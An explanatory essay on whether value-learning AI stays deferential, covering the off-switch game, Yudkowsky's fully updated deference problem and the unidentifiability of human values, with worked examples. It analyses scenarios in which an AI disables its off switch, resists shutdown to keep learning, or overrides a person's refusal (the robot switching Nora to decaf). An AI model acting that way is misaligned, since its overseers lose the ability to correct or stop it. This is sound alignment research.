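# Whether Unidentifiable Human Values Keep a Value-Learning AI Deferential

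## Why would an AI that is unsure of human values defer to people, and why might it stop?

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a machine tries to serve a person's values, which it has to infer from the person's behavior, instead of pursuing a fixed goal set by its designers. Researchers usually represent those values by a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number, with higher numbers for those the person prefers. A *value learner* is an AI that aims to satisfy a person's reward function without knowing what that function is. The approach is appealing partly because nobody can write human values down in full, and partly because it might help people keep control of the machine. A machine that is unsure what people want has some reason to take notice when they object, and advocates hope this will lead it to *defer*, meaning to let a human's decision,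 including a decision to switch it off, replace its own best guess.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, contrasts this with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that people have very little chance of specifying the objective completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board. A wrong objective would matter less if people could always turn the machine off, but being turned off would interfere with nearly every objective. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee cannot do so when it is off, so it has a reason to put its off switch out of reach, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

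### Three principles and a game

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes replacing the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It does not know at first what those preferences are. Everything it learns about them ultimately comes from human behaviour, which Russell defines broadly to include commands, requests, permissions and even inaction. The hope that the machine will defer to people rests on all three principles together, since its only objective is to satisfy preferences it does not know, and people are its source of information about them.

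Russell and his Berkeley colleagues turned the principles into a formal model, the *assistance game* (originally "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning"). In the simplest version, a human and a robot share one reward function, the human's, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function. As the human acts, the robot updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the updated set is its *posterior*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a babysitting robot. If the robot has a fixed instruction to take the children to the park on Saturdays, it will take them even when the park is on fire and their mother is barricading the door. If it is playing an assistance game, it treats the barricade as evidence about what she wants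 and stays at home.

The human in such a game is also a player, unlike in plain inference by observation. She knows that the robot is watching, and she can teach it. The robot can interpret her behaviour as teaching.

### The off-switch game

How much of a reason to defer does this give? Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, cut the assistance game down to a single decision in order to find out. The robot has some act in mind. The act is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability distribution over U. It moves first and has three options:

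- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The payoff is U.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can propose the act and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

The *incentive to defer*, written Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better of the other two options. If π(U) is the probability that the human lets the act go ahead when its value is U, then

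Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

where E stands for the robot's expectation.

Whether the robot has a reason to wait depends on π. Suppose the human pressed the off switch with some fixed probability, regardless of U. Waiting would then be worth some fraction of E[U], which can never exceed the larger of E[U] and 0. The robot would therefore have no reason to wait, however uncertain it was about U. Its uncertainty matters only when the human's decision carries information about U.

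Now suppose that the human is rational, meaning that she lets the act go ahead when U is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that Δ is then never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad. The formula is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

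The left-hand term is the good that the human's approval lets through, which is what a robot gains by waiting if it would otherwise have switched itself off. The right-hand term is the harm that the human's veto prevents, which is what a robot gains by waiting if it would otherwise have gone ahead. The smaller of the two counts because the robot is comparing waiting with its better alternative. Under the theorem, even a robot that is 99 per cent sure the act is good does better to ask, though perhaps not by much.

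The off-switch game improved on earlier work by giving the robot a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues had tried to adjust an AI's reward function so that it would permit shutdown, but the best they could get was an AI indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

### Booking a hotel

In Russell's numerical example of the game, a robot assistant named Robbie is considering booking an expensive hotel for Harriet. Robbie does not know how she will feel about the hotel and its price, so it treats every net value between −40 and 60 as equally likely. Booking outright is therefore worth 10 on average, and dropping the matter is worth 0. With only those two options, Robbie would book, at a considerable risk of making Harriet unhappy.

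Robbie can also explain the plan and let Harriet decide. There is a 40 per cent chance that the hotel has negative value for her, in which case she refuses and the payoff is 0. There is a 60 per cent chance that it has positive value, in which case she agrees and the payoff is between 0 and 60, with an average of 30. Asking first is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The theorem gives the same figure, since the hotels Harriet would veto have an average value of −20 and come up 40 per cent of the time, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

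The extra 8 comes entirely from what Harriet's answer reveals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the reasoning has the same form as a standard theorem in decision theory, which says that information never has negative expected value. I. J. Good published a well-known proof of it in 1967. The theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected reward, is certain to update by Bayes' rule, and can look at some evidence for free before it chooses. The agent's expected reward if it looks first is the value of the best act given each possible piece of evidence, averaged over the possibilities. This is at least as high as the expected reward of the best act chosen without looking, because the agent can still do whatever it would have done anyway, and it changes course only when the evidence makes another act look better.

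Deferring to Harriet is not quite the same as learning her answer, however, because a robot that defers must follow the answer, whereas one that merely learns it can still choose. The two lead to the same result as long as her answer always reflects what she wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows how they can differ, using a second hotel whose value to Harriet Robbie puts anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer misrepresents her preference, because of a mishearing or self-deception, for example, Robbie does better to book without asking. At 2 per cent, hearing her answer would still do no harm if Robbie were free to choose afterwards, but he would book whatever she said.

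In this model, the learner defers only because it gains from the information in the human's decision. It attaches no separate value to the human having the last word, so it has no reason to defer if it already has that information or can get it another way.

### How the incentive fades

The borrowing shows up in the arithmetic as Robbie learns more. Keep the hotel's average value at 10 and narrow the range around it:

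| Robbie's range for the value | Book outright | Ask first | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| −2 to 22 | 10 | 10.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, Robbie still does not know whether the hotel is worth 1 or 19 to Harriet, but he has no reason to ask because she would say yes at any value in that range. Δ depends on his uncertainty about whether she would decide differently from him, and a learner can lose that uncertainty while still being unsure about much else.

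Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over U. This distribution always leaves some probability on either side of zero, so Δ stays above zero, but it approaches zero as the spread narrows. Δ also shrinks as the average moves away from zero in either direction, because the better or worse an act looks, the less often the human would overrule the robot.

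Corollary 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues covers the case where the robot has finished learning and is certain of U. If it knows that the act is worth some positive amount, waiting for the human loses, on average, that amount multiplied by the chance that the human wrongly stops it. If it knows the act is harmful, waiting risks a wrong approval. Waiting is therefore optimal only if the human never errs, and even then it does no better than doing the right thing unasked. A robot certain of the values thus has no positive incentive to defer to anybody, and some incentive not to defer to a real person, who can err. In some settings people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But a car that was certain and wrong would have the same incentive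 not to defer to an adult.

Designers could try to keep the robot unsure, for instance by programming it to treat people's signals as noisier than they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy hint of what a customer wants. Raising the robot's uncertainty raised Δ, its incentive to defer. But the robot was most useful to the customer when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted, and beyond that point it became less useful as it became more deferential. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more acts to choose among. An assistant made artificially unsure is therefore safer partly because it gets less done, which makes it worth less to whoever pays for it.

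In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether a robot, Robbie, that learns more and more about a person, Harriet, will eventually stop deferring to her altogether, and he answers that it will. In one case this is benign. If Robbie's prior gives some probability, however small, to Harriet's true preferences, then Robbie becomes more accurate as it becomes more certain. By the time it stops deferring, it does what she would have done, so she never has a reason to switch it off.

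An AI may also stop deferring if its prior rules out the truth about human values. If Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents, but her robot Robbie starts out absolutely certain that she values it at between 25 and 75 cents, Robbie will grow increasingly sure that the value is 25 cents, the nearest one its prior allows. It will end up as a standard-model machine, pursuing a fixed objective that is wrong. Russell recommends a prior that allows every logical possibility, but concedes that this is harder than it sounds when preferences involve attributes of the world that nobody thought to list. He gives the example of a robot that manages the climate well by every measure it has but turns the sky orange, because the colour of the sky was not among those measures.

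### Learning first and acting afterwards

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human only by leaving the decision to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, "Human Compatible"*, adds that the game ends as soon as the human has chosen. In a longer game, a robot that knew of a fairly safe option, such as doing nothing, might disable the switch, take that option, and watch people until it understood why they had wanted to turn it off. Shah does not find this obviously alarming, since the robot would stay idle until it could be useful. He worries instead about a robot that becomes confident in the wrong reward function.

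Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the same possibility into a general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explainers. In his example, an AI has three candidate reward functions, U1, U2 and U3 (he calls them utility functions), and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome scores close to the maximum on all three. The AI also believes that people left to themselves would pursue something that scores fairly well on whichever function is correct.

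The AI sets to work on U1, and its programmers start walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U1 is wrong, which leaves U2 and U3 at one half each. It could carry on with U1 regardless, or gamble on U2 or on U3. It could aim for the best compromise between the two. Or it could shut down and leave people to get on with whatever they are really after. Shutting down beats the compromise whenever

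½ · U2(c) + ½ · U3(c) < ½ · U2(h2) + ½ · U3(h3)

where c is the compromise outcome, and h2 and h3 are what people would achieve unaided in the worlds where U2 and U3 respectively are correct. Some invented scores make the condition easier to see. Let the AI's best outcome for the correct function score 100, let the compromise score 50 on each, and let people on their own reach 70. Shutdown is worth 70 against 50, and the AI goes quietly, even though people are much worse than it is at getting what they want. They have the advantage of knowing which thing to aim at.

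The condition can fail. Yudkowsky notes that if the AI's only candidates for human values are a universe of paperclips and a universe of staples, filling half the universe with each will probably score better than anything people would plausibly do. But a realistic learner would have many dissimilar candidates, and no compromise is likely to do well on all of them, so the argument so far favours deference.

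Yudkowsky then gives the AI another option, which is to avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as it can about which function is correct, and optimise for that one. In the invented scores, this option gets close to 100 and shutdown gets 70. The AI had reason to defer to people because it assumed their behaviour is evidence of which function is correct. The same assumption gives it reason to study them, and once it has taken in all the evidence it can get, it has nothing further to gain from their decisions and no further reason to defer. Yudkowsky calls this problem *fully updated deference*.

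An AI that can foresee its later independence has a reason to protect it even before it finishes learning, because being shut down now would forfeit the 100 it expects to reach. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently capable learner will accept or resist correction just as it would if its designers had given it its final objective from the start. This does no harm if that objective is right, but if it is wrong, the AI's uncertainty while learning provides no protection.

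A reader commenting on *Problem of fully updated deference* observed that people who shut an AI down would most likely build a better one, perhaps a repaired version of the same AI, rather than go on unaided. That raises the 70, possibly by a lot, and makes shutdown more attractive, although the AI must then judge whether its successor would do the job better than it would.

In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell replied to Yudkowsky that staying switched on to watch people is itself an act. He argued that people may object to it, since the robot might be using up scarce resources or blocking the train tracks. Unless the robot is sure that its watching is harmless, the off-switch reasoning applies to the watching too, and the robot should ask. This seems right while the robot can still learn from people's objections. It doesn't cover what happens once the robot can't, and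 Yudkowsky's reply about that stage is hard to answer. He wrote that the AI stops exploring and starts acting when it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its remaining uncertainty, which means it can start acting while still unsure.

That reply allows for some uncertainty to remain when the learning stops, and Russell's benign yes does not. A prior that gives the true reward function some probability leads to the truth only if the evidence can distinguish that function from its rivals. Proofs show that behaviour alone cannot do this, because many different sets of values, each paired with suitable biases, predict exactly the same conduct. A value learner that relied on behaviour alone could watch people forever and still be unsure what they want. Would it then always keep some incentive to defer?

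## Why can't behaviour show what a person values?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer, from someone's behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a known reward function, such as 1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the inverse problem into machine learning in 2000. By then, economists had long been estimating people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields now use much the same mathematics. Both assume that people make the choices that maximise their expected reward.

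The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. The estimates only have to rank routes on roads much like the ones where people have already shown their preferences, so the developers don't need to know what travellers ultimately value.

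In the usual set-up, a person moves through a series of *states*. In a state s she takes an action a, which brings a reward r(s, a) and leads to a next state s′, which may depend partly on chance. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Her *policy*, π, specifies what she does in every state. The learner observes π, or a sample of it, and tries to infer r.

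To infer a person's values from her behaviour, an AI needs a model of how rewards lead to behaviour. The simplest model assumes she always takes the best action. Another, *noisy rationality*, assumes she takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the reward of taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what she can expect afterwards. Under this model, she usually picks the better options but sometimes makes mistakes.

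Under either model, more than one reward function fits any policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) distinguish ambiguity about the scale of the rewards, ambiguity from watching a person in too few environments, and ambiguity about how rational the person is.

Scale is the least troublesome. Doubling all the rewards changes the numbers without changing the preferences. Adding 5 to each reward can also leave the preferences unchanged, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, points out that this holds only if the added constant cannot affect how long the activity lasts. If every move in a game earns an extra 5 and the player can decide when the game ends, she has a reason to prolong it. Likewise, a bonus that a robot collected only while it was running would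 give it a reason to keep running.

### Rewards that agree until the world changes

Quite different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in one environment. The standard recipe for constructing them is *reward shaping*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where E is the average over the states that the action might lead to. The person now collects a bonus of γΦ on entering a state and pays a charge of Φ on leaving it. The charge comes one step after the bonus, so discounting shrinks it to the same size and the two cancel. Over a whole course of action, all that remains is the charge for leaving the starting state, which is the same whatever she does. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was.

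For noisily rational people, two reward functions produce the same policy in a given environment if and only if they differ by shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) sets out this result, which goes back to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends results of this kind to environments with infinitely many states and actions.

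Suppose a woman walks to work each morning and can go straight there or turn off through a park. A plain candidate for her reward function gives 3 for going straight, 0 for turning into the park and 0 for walking out at the far end. A shaped candidate also gives 3 for going straight, but 9 for turning into the park and −10 for walking out. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 under the shaped candidate, the same as under the plain one. Both candidates therefore predict that she will go straight, and watching her make this choice every morning can't show which one is correct.

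Then the council builds a shortcut that takes her from the turning directly to her office. The turning is still worth 0 on the plain candidate, so she does better to go straight. On the shaped candidate it is worth 9 with no later penalty, so she does better to take it. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem even if the streets stay the same. An AI that planned her route with γ = 0.5 would value the old detour at 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 on the shaped candidate and would send her through the park.

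The disagreement can be complete, as in an example adapted from Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On a slippery grid, someone who tries to step right has an equal chance of landing directly to the right, diagonally up and to the right, or diagonally down and to the right. Steps in other directions slip in the same way. Now let the reward depend on where she lands:

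| Where she lands | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally to the right | 1 | 2 |
| Directly to the left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally to the left | −1 | −2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both candidates, trying to step right is worth 1 on average and trying to step left is worth −1, so she heads right either way. If the grid dries out and she lands where she aims, she should still go right under A, but left under B. Skalse proves that if the dynamics of two environments differ at all, some reward functions that fit the same behaviour in one are practically opposites in the other. This is a worst-case result, and a learner might consider the extreme candidates unlikely, but it would need some reason besides the behaviour it had observed.

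The remedy is to watch the person in more environments. Watching her for a few mornings after the shortcut opens would be enough to tell the plain candidate from the shaped one. In general, a reward function that fits her behaviour in two environments can differ from the true one only in ways that don't affect her behaviour in either, and the more the environments differ, the fewer such ways there are. Armstrong and Mindermann note that watching someone act optimally under every possible set of dynamics would remove this ambiguity. Nobody can do that in practice, but every new environment gives the learner some new evidence.

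### What behaviour does reveal

Recent work by Skalse shows that, in a single environment, noisily rational behaviour reveals a person's complete ranking of policies, including policies she never follows. Her mistakes are informative because one she makes often probably matters little to her. If she never made mistakes, her behaviour would reveal which policies were best for her, but generally not how she ranked the rest.

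van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that behaviour also reveals how much better one policy is than another. Shaping moves the value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences between policies are the same for every candidate that fits. A learner can calculate them from a stand-in reward function, the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes each action. If a website removed one of its options, for instance, the learner could work out how much a user stood to lose, without ever finding out her actual rewards. The answer comes in units that depend on how noisy she is, because behaviour cannot separate strong preferences and a lot of noise from weak preferences and a little. It also holds only for the same environment and discount factor. Van der Laan and colleagues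 warn that comparisons under other conditions need further assumptions.

Researchers who want a single reward function have to add an assumption. Kang describes the usual one, in which the analyst sets the reward of one action in every state beforehand. In Rust's model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, and the other rewards then follow from the behaviour. But the analyst chose the rewards for replacing the engine, and a different choice would fit the same behaviour equally well.

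### When nobody knows how rational the person is

These results depend on the learner having the right model of how rewards lead to behaviour, and a wrong model is hard to detect from behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits noisy rationality under some reward function. A method built on that model will therefore return a reward function for anybody, but it may not be the one the person really has.

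Real people depart from the model, and not only at random. Armstrong and Mindermann mention many examples, including inconsistency over time, loss aversion, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Random mistakes average out over enough observations, but a biased person keeps making the same mistake, and a learner that expects only noise will take it for a preference.

Rohin Shah, introducing a post in which Armstrong presents the argument, says that a machine can't learn the biases and the reward function together "without more assumptions."

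Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her *planner*, a function that maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π. The learner must recover the right pair from π, which is like recovering two numbers from their product.

Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. So a person's behaviour fits any values at all if we assume she would have behaved that way regardless of what she valued.

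The learner cannot rule out such a planner by observation, because the planner fits every observation. Nobody believes that people have one, but the learner would need that assumption in advance. Other planners do respond to the reward function. For any pair (p, R) that fits, there is a reversed planner, −p, which responds to each reward function as p would respond to its negative. It describes a person who thwarts her own aims as effectively as the person described by p achieves hers. Since −p(−R) = p(R) = π, the opposite values fit the behaviour just as well.

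Watching her in more environments does not help this time, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already has perfect knowledge of the environment and of her whole policy. The learner can predict what she would do in every state, and a state can include her entire history. It can even predict what she would do if someone were manipulating or coercing her. Even with this knowledge, every reward function still fits her behaviour.

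Asking her what she values doesn't help either. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a plan for AI that begins by observing what the user "says and does". But in this framework, speaking is another action, so the policy already includes her answer to any question about her values. A planner that predicts everything else she does can predict that answer too.

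The gap also shows up in the probabilities. To weigh one reward function against another, a Bayesian learner needs the probability of the observed policy given each of them, which is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Without P(p), the probability that people have a given planner, the formula has no value. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further premise. They call the missing premises *normative assumptions*, and go on to argue that a preference for simple explanations cannot take their place.

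Reward functions are *prediction-identical* if each can be paired with a planner so that they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. By Theorem 1, all reward functions are prediction-identical if the learner allows every planner. The person's values are then *unidentifiable*, meaning no amount of behavioural evidence would single them out.

### The coffee drinker

Nora drinks coffee every morning and refuses decaf. She may like coffee, or she may be dependent on it and would be glad to be rid of it.

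To turn these into two planner-reward pairs, let C be 1 for a day with coffee and 0 for a day without, and let G stand for everything else she cares about, such as her work, friends and sleep. If she likes coffee, her reward function is G + C, and her planner can be an ordinary one that picks the actions that best serve her reward function and has her answer truthfully when someone asks what she values.

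If she is dependent, her reward function is G − C. Her planner first reverses the sign of the coffee term and then does exactly what the ordinary planner would do. This reversal is the formal counterpart of a craving. She is as sensible as anyone else about her work and her friends, but where coffee is concerned she acts and talks as though she valued it. Since the dependent planner turns G − C into G + C before it does anything else, the two pairs give the same policy:

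| Situation | What Nora does | If she likes coffee | If she is dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is coffee and decaf in the kitchen | Drinks the coffee | She enjoys it more | Decaf would not relieve the craving |
| There is only decaf | Refuses it and goes out for coffee | The coffee is worth the walk | The craving drives her out |
| A friend asks whether she likes coffee | Says that she loves it | She is telling the truth | She is deceiving herself |
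| A doctor offers a painless way to quit | Declines | She would lose a pleasure | The craving makes her decline something she would be glad of |
| She comes home after a week without coffee | Makes a pot | She has missed it | She relapses |
| Her household robot proposes to stop buying coffee | Tells it not to | She is protecting something she values | The craving makes her object |

The same problem would arise if Nora had given different answers. If she had told her friend that she wished she could stop, the learner could suppose that she was dependent and sincere. It could equally suppose that she liked coffee and was saying what she thought her friend wanted to hear. Whatever she does, each account of her values can be paired with a planner that would produce that behaviour.

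Most people would still feel able to tell an enthusiast from an addict, given enough time with her. Armstrong and Mindermann do not deny this, but they point out that people who make such judgements already hold assumptions about what cravings are like, when people tend to be sincere, and which kinds of behaviour count as mistakes. People mostly share these assumptions, so they tend to agree, but they did not get them from behaviour alone.

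Looking inside Nora's head might seem more promising. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting as though he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone could inspect it to see whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when its chances were good or when they were poor. That would seem to settle the question, provided that the variable called "probability of winning" really represented the probability of winning.

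To find values in a brain, someone would first have to work out what its activity represents, and then which activity amounts to valuing something and which to mere craving. Even complete knowledge of the mechanism may not be enough. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier post on the same argument, describes an agent programmed only to keep pressing one of two buttons and to switch to the other whenever an outsider presses a third button, marked X. We could say that the agent wants to press whichever button X currently indicates, or that it always wants to press the original button and X overrides its wishes half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann see the same question in manipulative advertising. If a machine shows people a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product, it might naïvely conclude that they really like it.

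### Which ambiguities matter for deference

Ambiguity about a person's values gives a value learner a reason to defer only if the values the person might have support opposite acts. If an act is good under all of them, the learner gains nothing by asking, as when Robbie knew the hotel was worth between 0 and 20 to Harriet.

Differences of scale alone never produce opposite recommendations, and neither does shaping if the AI acts in the environment where it watched the person and discounts the future as she does. But an advanced AI would probably create options that nobody had faced before, and the candidates could then lead to different recommendations, as they did when the grid dried out. Her reaction to the new options would help show which candidate was right, so the AI would have an ordinary reason to consult her until it had worked that out.

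Some ambiguity about rationality is harmless as well. Nora might drink coffee for the taste or for the alertness, but a robot deciding whether to buy more never needs to know which, because it should buy more in either case. The ambiguity matters if she might be either fond of coffee or dependent on it. Taking coffee off the shopping list is worth −1 a day to her if she is fond of it and +1 if she is dependent.

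Scale also starts to matter here. A robot that averages over the two accounts has to decide how much a day of unwanted dependence counts against a day of lost pleasure. If it counts ten times as much, then at even odds removing the coffee is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5 a day, so the robot will favour removing it. The robot cannot learn that ratio from Nora's behaviour, because a dependent planner that shrinks the coffee term tenfold as it reverses the sign would produce the same behaviour. If the robot asks her before it changes the list, she will tell it to keep buying coffee, as both accounts predict.

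## Does uncertainty that no evidence can resolve give any reason to defer?

Nora's answer helps her robot choose between the two accounts of her only if it makes one of them more likely relative to the other. Call the accounts A and B, each made up of a reward function and a planner. After the robot observes some evidence e, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | e) / P(B | e) = P(A) / P(B) × P(e | A) / P(e | B)

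The first ratio on the right is the odds the robot started with. The second compares how probable e was under each account. If A and B are prediction-identical, e was equally probable under both, so the second ratio is 1 and the odds do not change.

This applies to anything Nora might do, including pressing the robot's off switch. When Harriet vetoed a hotel, Robbie learned that the hotel was bad for her, because she would have agreed to a good one. Nora vetoes decaf whether she likes coffee or is dependent on it, so the robot can't learn from her veto which is true.

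Evidence can still change the probabilities of the two accounts, but not the ratio between them. Suppose the robot starts out 35 per cent sure that Nora likes coffee and 15 per cent sure that she is dependent. It gives the other 50 per cent to a third account, on which she drinks coffee out of habit and would accept decaf just as readily. When she refuses decaf, the robot rules out the third account, and the other two rise to 70 and 30 per cent. The robot has learned a good deal about Nora, but the odds of liking to dependence are still 7 to 3. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that once the robot can predict everything she does, it cannot learn anything more by watching her.

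In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this to a rival theory of gravity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity says it should move. No observation could favour either theory, so a physicist who starts out thinking the angels a million times less likely will always think so. This does no harm in physics, because both theories predict the same planetary motions. But an AI that infers people's values will also act on them, and values that predict behaviour equally well can lead it to do very different things. One reader gave the example of an AI that concludes that people want heroin, because those who try it behave as though they do, and treats everyone else's abstinence as a mistake. Another reader noted that even the angels would matter to someone who cared about them. That person's actions would depend on how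 likely they initially thought angels were, and would be the same whether or not angels existed.

### Acting on the average

A learner in this position still has to choose what to do, and the off-switch game assumes that it maximises expected reward. Since it can't reduce its uncertainty, it acts as though the person's reward function were the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this as a well-known fact about agents that cannot learn any more about their reward.

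The reason is that a plan's value is a weighted sum of rewards. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that a plan leads to action a in state s, with later times discounted. Under a reward function r, the plan is worth the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions. If the learner gives candidates r₁ and r₂ probabilities p and 1 − p, the plan's expected value is

p Σ d · r₁ + (1 − p) Σ d · r₂ = Σ d · (p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂)

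The right-hand side is the value of the same plan under the average reward function. Ranking plans by expected value therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their value under that function.

The step from left to right works only if d is the same under both candidates. When Robbie asks Harriet about the hotel, d differs, because the plan "ask her and do as she says" leads to a booking if the hotel is good for her and to no booking if it is bad. Asking is valuable here because the outcome depends on the truth. With Nora, the same plan leads to coffee under either candidate, so asking her has no advantage over simply buying the coffee.

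The average of the possible reward functions can differ from all of them. Nora's reward function is G + C if she likes coffee and G − C if she is dependent, so if the robot gives dependence a probability of q, the average is G + (1 − 2q)C. When q is 1/2, the coffee term vanishes. The robot then acts as if she does not care whether she has coffee, and would stop buying it to save a few pence, even though coffee affects her reward under both possible functions.

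Averaging does less damage when the learner knows how rational the person is. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study a learner that has to carry a person's behaviour over to a new environment without further data, when many reward functions fit what it has seen. They prove that minimising the average loss over those functions amounts to planning with their weighted average. If the person always acts optimally and the weights are chosen to treat all policies alike, then in each state she visits, that average gives 1 for doing what she did and 0 for anything else. The learner therefore tries to repeat her actions. In the original environment, a plan that is best under the average is also best under her true reward function, but in a new environment it may not be.

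Even here, the weights need to be chosen carefully. Lazzati and Metelli show that a learner that gives equal weight to every reward function with values between −1 and 1 still treats some policies as more likely than others before it has seen anyone act.

When the learner does not know how rational the person is, candidate reward functions can conflict even in the environment where it watched her. If it gave every reward function the same probability as its negative, the average reward would be zero everywhere, and it would have no reason to prefer letting her decide, or any other plan.

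A learner that expects to discover the truth later, by contrast, has a reason to keep its options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes an assistance game in which the AI can learn nothing about the reward function until a certain time, when it learns the correct one. Before then, its best policy trades expected reward against its ability to serve whichever function turns out to be correct. Nora's robot would have this reason not to throw out her coffee machine today if it expected a reliable test for dependence next month, but not if no such test could ever exist.

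### Nora's refusal in numbers

Suppose the robot is considering permanently switching Nora to decaf. The switch is worth +60 to her if she is dependent and −40 if she likes coffee. She will refuse either way, so proposing the switch and letting her decide is worth 0, the same as dropping the idea.

At even odds, making the switch without asking is worth ½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10. The incentive to defer, Δ, is therefore 0 − 10 = −10, so the robot switches her to decaf despite an objection it had fully predicted before forming the plan.

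If the robot puts the probability of dependence at 30 per cent, the switch is worth 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10, so it now leaves the coffee alone. It would have done the same if Nora had been away and unable to object, so it is not acting out of respect for her wishes, though it might look that way to an onlooker. The switch breaks even at a probability of 40 per cent, and the robot will make it if its prior is higher than that, whether or not Nora refuses.

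The table compares this case with one in which Nora would approve the switch if she were dependent and refuse it if she liked coffee. Each Δ is the value of asking minus the value of the better alternative, either switching without asking or doing nothing.

| Probability of dependence | Switch unasked | Ask, if she always refuses | Δ | Ask, if she approves only when dependent | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
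| 30% | −10 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 | −10 | 30 | 20 |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | −50 | 54 | 4 |

In each row, the robot is equally unsure about the two Noras, because the possible values and their probabilities are the same. At even odds, it loses 10 by deferring to the first Nora and gains 20 by deferring to the second. The difference comes entirely from whether Nora's decision depends on what is good for her.

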